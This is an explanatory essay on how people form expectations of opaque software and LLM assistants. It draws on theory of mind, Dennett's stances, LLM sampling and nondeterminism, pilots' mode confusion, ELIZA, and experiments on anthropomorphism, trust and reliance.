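# Why people find opaque software hard to predict, and what that does to trust in automated decisions

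## What a theory of mind for software would be

People form expectations about what software will do, and they act on them whether or not they know how it works. Psychologists, philosophers and designers have studied such expectations for decades under several names. The subject has become more important with AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce an answer piece by piece. The answers read like a person's, and users readily judge them as they would a person's.

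Suppose a bookkeeper asks a software assistant why a tax spreadsheet gives the wrong total, and it finds a circular reference that her colleagues had missed for a week in a chain of forty formulas. She then pastes in a list of 212 invoices and asks how many are overdue. If a colleague had found the circular reference, she wouldn't check the count, because she knows from a lifetime among people that anyone who can do that can count invoices. But she has only one good answer from the assistant to go on, and she can't infer from it that counting is easier for the assistant than tracing formulas, so she doesn't know whether she needs to check.

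Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, give examples of the same trouble. They write that language models are good at producing a poem in Spanish or five random numbers, but bad at it when the poem must have exactly 25 words or the numbers must average ten. A current model may well manage all four tasks, and Saßmannshausen and Wagener stress that the line between success and failure keeps moving. Even if the examples are out of date, their diagnosis still holds. Users start by thinking of the software as a machine that either works or doesn't, and when that fails they think of it as a coworker, which doesn't fit either.

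### Three names for a user's expectations

People often predict what somebody will do by working out what that person thinks and wants. If a man doesn't know that his wife has moved the car keys, we can predict that he will look for them in the old place because he believes they are still there. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who were studying chimpanzees, called this capacity a theory of mind. An individual has one if he imputes mental states to himself and to others, such as intention, knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. They thought the word "theory" was justified because nobody can observe these states directly and because inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes Premack's later explanation that an ape with a theory of mind would have to attribute states of mind to another ape and use them to predict and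 explain its behaviour.

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, and it need not represent any minds. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry small-scale models of the world in their heads and try out actions on them before acting. Philip Johnson-Laird developed this into an account of reasoning in *Mental Models* (1983), proposing that people picture the situations in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true there too. Donald Norman applied the idea that same year to the devices people use.

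Norman observed that users' mental models were incomplete and that people could hardly "run" them to see what would happen next. Users forgot details, confused similar devices, and kept up superstitious habits they knew were unnecessary because the habits took so little effort. Doyle and Ford's *Mental Models Concepts* quotes Jay Forrester's earlier remark that a mental model can change during a single conversation. Norman distinguished these mental models from conceptual models, which people devise deliberately to understand or teach a system. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* explains his view that the designer's understanding rarely reaches the user because the designer can communicate only through the "system image", meaning the product as the user meets it. With a chat assistant, the system image is a text box that looks the same for a poem, a tax question and a count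 of invoices, so it gives the bookkeeper very little to build a model from.

Theory of machine is the newest of the three terms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, use it for what ordinary people believe about how an algorithm's judgment differs from a person's in the information it takes in, how it processes that information, and what it produces. "Computers don't slip on sums the way I do" belongs to a theory of machine because it compares the two. "It reads the list from the top and gets worse towards the bottom" is part of a mental model, whether or not it is correct. When the bookkeeper tells herself that the assistant understood what she wanted, she is using her theory of mind.

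The distinction between theory of mind and people's models of machines is not strict. Saßmannshausen and Wagener reserve theory of mind for intentional agents and mental models for technologies, but they grant that people also attribute intentions to machines. Rebholz, in *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence*, describes theory of machine as reminiscent of theory of mind because people also ascribe thought processes to algorithms. He thinks the comparison with people is too narrow, since users also compare one AI system with another. That seems right for anyone who uses two assistants side by side. What they have learned about one may be a poor guide to the other.

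### Dennett's three stances

None of these definitions settles when it makes sense to predict a machine from its supposed beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up that question in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He imagined playing against a chess computer and described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting its next move.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. A player could in principle trace the electrical energies through the whole computer until it prints its reply, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. People therefore save the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that nothing will happen when you type because the machine isn't plugged in. It is the only stance that lets them predict a malfunction.

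Someone who takes the design stance uses knowledge of how the program works, assumes that each part does its job, and follows the instructions through to the move, without considering the physics. The parts may be as large as a routine that generates strategies or as small as a transistor. People routinely predict simpler things this way, as when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin, without needing a theory of metals.

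In the intentional stance, the player ignores how the machine is built. She considers its goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules), and its information (the position on the board). Then she works out the best move and expects the machine to make it. Dennett thought this was a human player's best hope against the best programs of 1971, because they had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

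The stances can lead to different predictions. Suppose a chess program looks exactly four moves ahead and picks the line that leaves it with the most material. Its opponent offers a pawn, and taking it will lose the program a rook on the fifth move. The opponent, who takes the intentional stance, expects the program to leave the pawn alone, as a strong player would. Someone who has read the code correctly expects the program to take it.

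Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. He wrote that the calculation comes out the same whether we call them beliefs, "belief-analogues" or stored information. Whether something is an intentional system depends on whether somebody can usefully predict it in this way. The definition that Stich (2011) quotes in *Collected Papers, Volume 1* is that an object is an intentional system whenever one can successfully adopt the stance toward it.

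### When the assumption of rationality pays

The intentional stance predicts a system well when the system behaves roughly as a rational agent with known goals and information would. A chess player who takes this stance toward a machine assumes that it functions as its designers intended and that the design is optimal, so it will "choose" the most rational move. She needs some reason to believe this, and for chess programs the reason was the programmers' skill. For creatures on an unknown planet, Dennett suggested, the reason would be natural selection, because whatever has survived there must respond more or less suitably to common events in its surroundings.

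Even then, prediction can fail. The player may not know which goals and what information to assume, there may be no single best move, or she may be too weak to find it. Anyone who plays a modern chess engine has this last problem. She can predict with great confidence that she will lose, but she can predict hardly any of the engine's moves.

The bookkeeper is worse off than the chess player, because chess has one goal and a fixed set of rules, and a user can state both. Training has shaped the assistant towards something, much as selection shapes an animal, but she doesn't know quite what, or for which tasks the shaping has worked. If she could assume the assistant was optimally designed for every task, she could trust its count of invoices and the rest of its work. She can't assume that, so she ranks tasks by how hard people find them.

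The intentional stance does not supply such a ranking. Dennett called his procedure a "conceptually innocent" sort of anthropomorphism (the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human). It applies only the categories of rationality, perception and action to the alien creatures, not human foibles and inclinations. Going from "it traced forty formulas" to "it can count" assumes more, namely that the order of difficulty is the same for software as it is for people.

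People are also slow to give up the assumption of rationality. Dennett observed that when a prediction about somebody fails, we first adjust what we think the person knew or wanted, supposing for example that he didn't hear or doesn't know English. We question whether he is rational only later. The bookkeeper would probably do the same. If the assistant reports 31 overdue invoices and there are 38, she may conclude that it took "overdue" to mean more than thirty days late, reword the request, and still believe that it can count. Sometimes she will be right about the misunderstanding, which makes the habit hard to unlearn.

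Stephen Stich objected that the account already fails for human beings, who hold plenty of irrational beliefs that nobody could derive from an assumption of rationality. The objection is fair, and the problem is greater with machines. People cope with each other's irrationality partly because they know it from experience. They forget names, miscount when tired and cling to first impressions, and they expect others to do the same. A user has no such experience of an unfamiliar program's typical mistakes.

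### What closes the design stance

The bookkeeper could avoid much of this guesswork if she could take the design stance and look up how the assistant counts. She can't because the assistant is opaque, meaning that its users cannot see or follow how it gets from input to output. Jenna Burrell's paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity.

Burrell identifies three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state hides how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill, since most of the people a program affects can't read its code even when it is published. The third is the scale and form of learned models. Such a model consists of a very large number of numerical values, adjusted bit by bit during training, and these values don't combine in the steps a person would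 follow to reason about the same task.

These obstacles have different remedies. A court can address secrecy by ordering a company to disclose its code, and training or a hired expert can make up for a lack of skill. Neither helps much with a learned model, because even an expert with full access to the file can't tell from reading it whether the assistant counts invoices reliably. The bookkeeper will often face all three obstacles together.

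"Opaque" may be a misleading word for deep neural networks. *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, a philosophical paper that starts from Burrell's definition, concedes that in a sense these networks are not opaque. Anyone with the file can inspect every number in it and repeat every multiplication, but would still not understand why those multiplications give a particular answer. The paper also distinguishes inference-opacity, which concerns how a finished network gets from an input to an output, from training-opacity, which concerns how training produced that network. A user deciding whether to trust the next answer is dealing mainly with inference-opacity.

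Software was opaque before machine learning, as Dennett's remark about the chess designers shows. But the people who wrote the rules of those chess programs could have followed them with enough patience, whereas no one wrote a rule for how a language model counts.

### The dispute over "theory of mind of AI"

The phrase "theory of mind of AI" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can refer to a capacity of the machine. Researchers have given language models the tests psychologists use on people, and some report human-level scores. The phrase can also refer to a person's theory about the machine, such as the bookkeeper's.

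A 2025 position paper, *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, criticises claims that machines possess a theory of mind. It argues that researchers are really discussing the prediction of behaviour and the correction of biases, not genuine mental states. The paper attributes the test scores to mimicry and questions whether tests made for individual humans suit AI systems at all. It proposes studying the person and the system together as they interact.

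Researchers who study animal behaviour have had a similar dispute. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk point out that a chimpanzee who sees another with pursed lips and bristling hair can classify this as a "threat display", expect a charge, and get out of the way. The chimpanzee has then formed an abstract category of behaviour and used it to make a good prediction, but successful prediction alone doesn't show whether the chimpanzee also thinks of the other as angry.

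Some of what users like the bookkeeper know about an assistant is surely just knowledge of its habits, and "theory of mind" is too grand a name for that. A person who has noticed that an assistant's page references are often wrong needs no opinion about what it believes. But the two kinds of knowledge lead to different expectations in new cases. Having noticed the wrong page references, the bookkeeper will expect errors in other page references. If she thinks the assistant *knows tax law*, she will expect everything from it that she would expect from a person who knows tax law, including things she has never seen it do. Attributing knowledge to the assistant changes her behaviour even if the machine has no mental states.

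From here on, theory of mind refers only to a person's capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to something and to predict its behaviour from them. Saying that someone applies it to software leaves open whether the software has a mind.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

The bookkeeper's expectations matter because they affect whether she checks the count. Trust is the expectation that a system will do what one needs when one can't be sure that it will, while reliance is acting on the system's output. A clerk may rely on a program without trusting it because there is no time to do otherwise. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, case by case, so a user would trust an assistant with formulas but not with counting if it is reliable only with formulas. Both too much trust and too little can do harm. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational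 AI* mentions people who rely too heavily on a chatbot for legal advice or mental health, and sceptics who ignore useful corrections from a language-learning app.

Logg and colleagues measured reliance in a way that makes the difference plain. A participant makes an estimate, sees a piece of advice, and may then revise. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

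weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then revised their guesses after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. Because the advice was identical, the difference must come from what participants believed about its source.

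Participants relied more on the algorithm than on a person, but still less than they should have. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314 people. For the best accuracy, participants should have given the single person's advice a weight of 50% and the average of 314 people a weight of 100%. On average, they gave the person 24% and the algorithm 34%, staying closer to their own guesses in both cases. The shortfall was much larger for the algorithm, even though participants had read that its advice was based on 314 people's estimates.

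## Why software that follows rules is hard to predict

People usually start judging how far to rely on a program by watching what it does. They try something, see the result, and expect the same result next time. That works for a pocket calculator, where the same input always gives the same output. Most ordinary software is also deterministic, meaning that the same input and internal state always give the same output. The internal state is everything the program has stored so far. A user who sees only the input can therefore do the same thing twice and get different results.

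Each independent on/off setting doubles the number of possible combinations. Thirty settings allow 2³⁰, a little over a billion, so nobody learns such a program by trying them all.

### Modes that change by themselves

A mode is a part of the internal state that changes what an input does. Caps lock is a simple one, and most people have typed in capitals by mistake because they didn't notice it was on. Airliners have many more modes, and some of the best evidence on how people cope with them comes from pilots.

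Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and its flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. In some modes the system follows the whole route, and in others it only holds a heading or a rate of climb set by the pilot. It also changes modes without a command. If a pilot selects a climb too steep for the aircraft to maintain its speed, the system switches from "vertical speed" mode to "level change" mode, and the rate of climb may change dramatically. This is a fixed safety rule, but a pilot who has forgotten it experiences an automation surprise, an action by an automated system that its operator did not expect. Pilots who are mistaken about which mode is active have mode confusion.

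Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe times when the flight computer had surprised them, and 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Another 38 concerned the logic the computer uses to plan climbs and descents. In one incident, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew never updated the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft stayed level. By the time the crew worked out why, their airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. Once they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

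Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply, so these counts can't show how often surprises happen. The experiment that followed is more informative because every pilot faced the same situations. Twenty airline pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in this kind of cockpit, and the other six were finishing their training. Fewer than six pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route.

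The pilots did much worse with unusual events. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked them how they would abort it at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Below 64 knots, the automatic system will push the throttles forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the twenty left out that step. Later, the experimenters switched off the simulated glideslope signal, which guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display where the indication had disappeared.

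The pilots described the aborted takeoff but did not perform it, and some said afterwards that they would have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that they would have thought of it in time. Most of these pilots had long experience with the system, which had taught them how it behaves on ordinary flights but little about states that those flights never reach.

This confusion can be serious in flight. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, describes a human-factors report that gave mode confusion as its main example of how design can leave crews open to misunderstanding. He also describes recordings from an airliner that crashed at Nagoya, in which the crew is confused and finally panics.

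### Programs that nobody understands any longer

The pilots could at least have asked the engineers which rule had applied. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that for many large programs, nobody is left who could answer that kind of question.

*Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976), an extract from Weizenbaum's book, describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe that can be almost unlimited in complexity and that follows its laws to the letter. But a programmer can write these laws without foreseeing all their consequences. In a passage that Natalie quotes in a blog post, Weizenbaum rejects the belief that people can program only what they thoroughly understand. He says that programming, like any other form of writing, is often experimental.

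Software gets harder to predict as it grows. Weizenbaum observed that teams build large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers have moved on by the time the system is in use. No single person or small team then understands the whole system. Institutions act on rules that nobody can state, and they hesitate to change the program because a change in one place may break something elsewhere. In the thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg and Weizenbaum argue that the less people can understand a system, the more they have to take it on trust.

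Weizenbaum's argument can be taken too far. Millions of people can predict what their word processor will do, although probably nobody alive understands all of its code. They can do this because the program behaves regularly in the situations they meet. Not understanding the code becomes a problem when a rare combination of settings comes up or somebody changes the program, because then neither the user nor the expert can work out what will happen. The results fit this pattern, since the pilots handled the routine tasks but had trouble with the rare ones.

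### How a language model picks its words

Most of the variability in a language model's output comes from chance that developers add on purpose at the last step, because they want varied language. Nobody wrote the model's rules, but a trained network with fixed numerical values is in theory deterministic, as Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*

The network takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. The usual formula for the probabilities is the softmax function:

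pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose the text so far is "This invoice is" and only three words can come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overdue | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
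| paid | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| missing | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Every column uses the same scores. At T = 1, the software writes "overdue" about two times out of three and "paid" about one time in four. A higher temperature shifts probability from the highest-scoring word to the others, and a lower one does the reverse. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

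Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each of 200 steps, the software picks it every time in only 13% of answers (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Many of the less likely picks will be harmless changes of wording. But the network computes the next scores from the text so far, including every token the software has picked, so after "This invoice is paid" the rest of the answer will probably be about a paid invoice.

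In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) showed this with a classroom version of Twenty Questions. Tufino told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was thinking of an object but didn't name one. In one game, after the model answered that the object was man-made, Tufino asked "Is it relatively small?" sixteen times, each time from that same point, and got "Yes" fourteen times and "No" twice. A game that continued from "Yes" ended with a lamp, and one that continued from "No" ended with a car.

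The game had no stored object, but teachers who tried it asked how the model decides which object to pick at the beginning, a natural question because a human player does pick one. Tufino designed the game to leave the answers open, and one conversation can't show how much a model varies in general. He explains that the same sampling gives stable results on textbook physics problems because almost all the probability lies on one way of solving them. A user will therefore see steady answers to some questions and changing answers to others, with nothing on the screen to show which kind a new question is.

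### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. This removes chance from the choice, but the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

Software that follows rules can be hard to predict partly because computers round numbers. They often store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The computer may round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

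A language model can answer the same request differently because the number of requests its server handles together varies. The server processes several users' requests in one batch to save time, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. This can change the rounding slightly. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and with it the rest of the answer. Many engineers blamed the chips, which carry out thousands of calculations in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this can't be the main cause, because when a graphics processor multiplies the same two tables of numbers a thousand times, the results agree to the last digit.

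So the server is deterministic in the same sense as the flight management system. Exactly the same set of requests would produce the same answers. But a user sees only her own request and doesn't know how busy the server is.

A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that a thousand runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. With new routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand answers were identical, but a test that had taken 26 seconds took 42. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post about the same work, reports that the varying answers had matched for the first 102 tokens.

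The blog post seems too pessimistic in calling this a fundamental trade-off that nobody can simply patch, since anyone willing to accept slower answers can get identical ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced such an option that same month for SGLang, a program for running language models.

Giving the same answer to the same input every time makes software easier to test, but it doesn't make it predictable. A deterministic model that miscounts a list of invoices will miscount it the same way every time, but the bookkeeper still can't tell before the first run that the count will be wrong.

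### When the same question is not the same input

A user may also change the input without meaning to. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) put twenty questions to ChatGPT 3.5 in September 2023. They asked each question in two conversations, then followed up with a reworded version in one and "Is it a correct answer?" in the other. Most of the differences were only in phrasing, but sometimes the main answer changed. They also report that ChatGPT, when asked which country has the highest life expectancy, sometimes answered Japan and sometimes Hong Kong. Earlier research they cite found that language models answered differently when a noun changed from singular to plural. These were much older models, and the rates may have changed a lot since, but a reworded question is still a different input.

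Conversation history is easier to overlook. Tufino explains that the model keeps no memory from one message to the next. The chat application stores the dialogue and sends the relevant parts with each new message. If the bookkeeper doubts the count of 31 and asks again in the same chat, the model's input includes the 31 and her doubts. A colleague who types the same words in a new chat gives the model a different input.

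Updates also make software hard to predict. Hoefer, in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, observes that a company can replace the model behind an application while the screen stays the same. What users had learned about the old model may then no longer hold. Pilots ran into a milder form of this problem in the 1990s. Sarter and Woods collected 54 reports about data that the flight computer rejected, many of them because the airline was using three slightly different software versions that required the same instruction in different formats. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help the pilots find the right format.

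### How often two users get different answers

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly with probability 0.8, independently each time, and two clerks ask it once each. Both get the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both get a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the remaining cases one clerk gets a right answer and the other a wrong one:

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

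So in 32% of such pairs, the two clerks have opposite experiences of the same system, although they did the same thing. If they talk about it, they may well invent a reason for the difference.

Asking the same question twice is more useful when a model's errors are independent, as the first model's are. If only one wrong answer is possible, two matching answers from that model are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). Imagine a second model that always answers four questions out of five correctly and always gets the fifth wrong. Its accuracy is also 80%, but two clerks who ask it the same question never disagree, so matching answers are right 80% of the time, just like single ones. Real models make both kinds of error, and a clerk who gets the same answer twice can't tell which kind she might be looking at.

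### What people make of varying answers

Most chat applications show one answer at a time, which hides the variation between answers. To find out what happens when people see it, Lee and colleagues asked 252 people online which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each participant then read one, two or three passages the researchers had prepared with GPT-3.5. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants answered three questions about what they had read and rated how capable the AI was.

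People who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI, by about 0.16 of a standard deviation after adjustment for other differences. They also understood the text slightly better, though this result is less solid. Average comprehension was about the same with and without conflict until the researchers adjusted for things like the share of correct passages, and even then the benefit held only for people who read two passages, not three.

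The clearest difference was in how many people changed their answers. Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer after reading a single passage or several that agreed. When two passages agreed and a third conflicted, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. Of the 57, 19 had first answered correctly and then read only wrong passages, and 18 of them abandoned their correct answer. Some people may have just reported what the passages said, since the task was a reading test. But that is also true of those who read conflicting passages, and more of them kept their own answer.

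However, conflict is not always a useful warning. Lee and colleagues used their data to simulate models of different accuracy. Three passages lowered people's opinion of the AI even when the simulated model was nearly always right.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at their university one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers to the same question, and ten answers with similar passages marked in colour. Everyone saw all three versions. The researchers found no significant effect on workload, trust or how human the system seemed.

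The study could still have missed a real effect. With 19 people who each saw every version, it had an 80% chance (the usual standard) of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations by the same standard would take roughly 300 people. Swoopes and colleagues suggest that they may have had too few participants. More participants would not have solved a second problem, which is that some questions produced ten answers that agreed and others produced ten that clashed. If agreement raises trust and conflict lowers it, the two effects cancel out in the average.

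Interviews with 19 people are useful for finding out which interpretations exist. If one person in ten reads variation in a certain way, a sample of this size has an 86% chance of including at least one such person. But it can't show how common that reading is, especially when nearly all the participants are graduate students, many in computer science.

Several participants took agreement among the answers as proof that they were correct. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." An example in the paper shows the danger. GPT-4 had to work out which of three women has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in hers, so anyone who went by the majority would have been wrong.

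The participants also disagreed about what conflicting answers meant. One concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another thought the variety of facts showed how knowledgeable it was. One person called the output "word salad", and another found the system very lifelike because the answers differed. A participant who had asked for advice on work-life balance explained that variation might seem human because a person asked the same thing ten times will give different answers, even if the main point stays the same.

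## Treating the machine as if it had a mind

People readily compare software with themselves, and they were doing so long before it could write a decent paragraph.

### A program that turned sentences around

Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) is the first documented case. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence the user typed for a keyword, split the sentence around it, and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", a rule for "I am" could turn it into "How long have you been unhappy?" If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had mentioned earlier.

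Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can ask almost anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and her psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats," she assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and attributed to the program a purpose it didn't have.

Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. She treated the exchange as a private conversation, although she knew ELIZA was a program. The story doesn't quite prove that she believed ELIZA understood her, as people often claim, since people also want privacy when they write a diary.

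### Why people start from what they know about people

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On Seeing Human* (2007) that anthropomorphism in general depends on what people know, how much they want to predict a thing's behavior, and how much they want company.

People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so when they meet something unfamiliar, they start from what they know about people. They correct this afterwards only if they know something better and take the trouble. Wanting to predict what a thing will do also encourages them to see a mind in it, because a thing with beliefs and goals seems less random than one without them. Lonely people want company most, so they should be readier to see a companion in a pet or a gadget.

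In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz and colleagues tested whether people attribute more of a mind to machines they find hard to predict. People whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires. That is only a correlation, but the researchers also varied how they described gadgets, and people attributed more of a mind to the ones that sounded unpredictable.

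Two of the three conditions apply to the bookkeeper. She doesn't know how the assistant works, and she badly wants to know whether its count will be right. There is no sign that she is lonely, which is the third condition. If Epley and colleagues are correct, people rely most on what they know about humans when a thing is strange and erratic, which is when they have least reason to think it works like a person.

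Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, consider an evolutionary explanation. Someone who hears leaves rustle is safer assuming there is a lion, even if it usually turns out to be nothing, so humans may have evolved to detect agents too readily. This could explain why the impression of a mind comes so fast. But wrongly believing that a chatbot has understood a tax question could do much more harm than briefly running from a lion that isn't there.

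### Politeness to a computer

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply social rules to computers without believing that computers are people. In one experiment from this research, participants worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated the computer's performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper, much as people soften criticism of someone who is in the room. Participants denied that they would treat a computer this way.

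This claim differs from Epley and colleagues' because someone can be polite to a computer out of habit, without holding any belief about its mind that she could use to predict it. The habit may also fade. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers in 2023 and no longer found the effect. She suggested that people may respond socially only to new kinds of technology.

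In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted that a student would use it more the following week better than any completed task did. Ammari and colleagues explain this with Nass and Reeves's idea that people apply social rules to computers, since admitting a fault and making amends is one of the most firmly established of those rules.

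ChatGPT mostly apologises when a student has complained, so another possible explanation is that students who bother to complain were going to stay anyway. But if the apology itself reassures them, it may also mislead them. A colleague who apologises for a miscount will usually be more careful next time, while a chatbot's apology normally has no effect on how it behaves in a new chat.

### What a five-minute video changes

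Companies and journalists describe language models in very different ways, and the description might affect how far people reason about the models as if they were human. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using three short videos with the same narrator, introduction and ending. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word, another presented them as tools and gave advice on wording requests, and the third presented them as social companions. The researchers based the three descriptions on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.

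In November 2024, 470 American adults without a background in computing watched either one of the videos or no video. They then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
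| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. Still, an emotional rating of 2.15 is close to the bottom of the scale, and few viewers can have believed that the software has feelings. Trust in the models' output was lowest after the companion video (4.31) and highest after the tool video (4.77).

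To see whether the videos affected reliance, Chen and colleagues recruited another 604 people in August 2025. They answered eight obscure two-choice factual questions, reading a reply from a fictitious assistant, Theta, before each answer. Half of Theta's replies were wrong and half contradicted themselves. One reply stated that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government has completely banned diving there, then that licensed companies run dives.

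The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but it hardly affected what they did. In all four groups, participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time. Only the machine video made a clear difference. Its viewers agreed with 87% of the consistent replies and 57% of the contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% for participants as a whole.

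The machine video made people warier of contradictions, although it didn't change how much of a mind they saw in the software. The extra wariness couldn't make their answers more accurate, because the contradictory replies in this experiment were right as often as the consistent ones. In ordinary use, a reply that contradicts itself is probably more likely to be wrong, so noticing the contradiction would help.

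Attributing a mind to software may still affect how much people rely on it. People who gave language models higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point was associated with an estimated 18% increase in the odds of agreement, equivalent to a rise from 75% agreement to about 78%. The companion video had added only half a point in the first experiment, so even if higher ratings cause agreement, the video should add only one or two percentage points. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, since the estimate for each group has a margin of about five points either way. The correlation may also have another cause, since people who have had good experiences with chatbots may both rate them as clever and accept their answers.

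By preparing Theta's replies in advance, the researchers also ensured that a description of Theta could not change its replies by changing what users wrote. MIT Media Lab's *Trusting ChatGPT helps to improve it* describes an earlier experiment in which people's prior beliefs about a chatbot affected how reliable, empathetic and effective they found it. One of that experiment's researchers explained that a description changes how users behave, which in turn changes how the chatbot responds. A user who expects a caring listener may write more openly and get a warmer reply, which seems to confirm what she expected.

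### An error or an act

In the second experiment, people who watched the companion video and then worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had only watched it (5.41 against 5.83). This suggests that working with a faulty assistant can weaken the influence of a description, but the evidence is weak because the researchers found no such difference across all the groups together. People's new view of the assistant seems to depend on what else they know.

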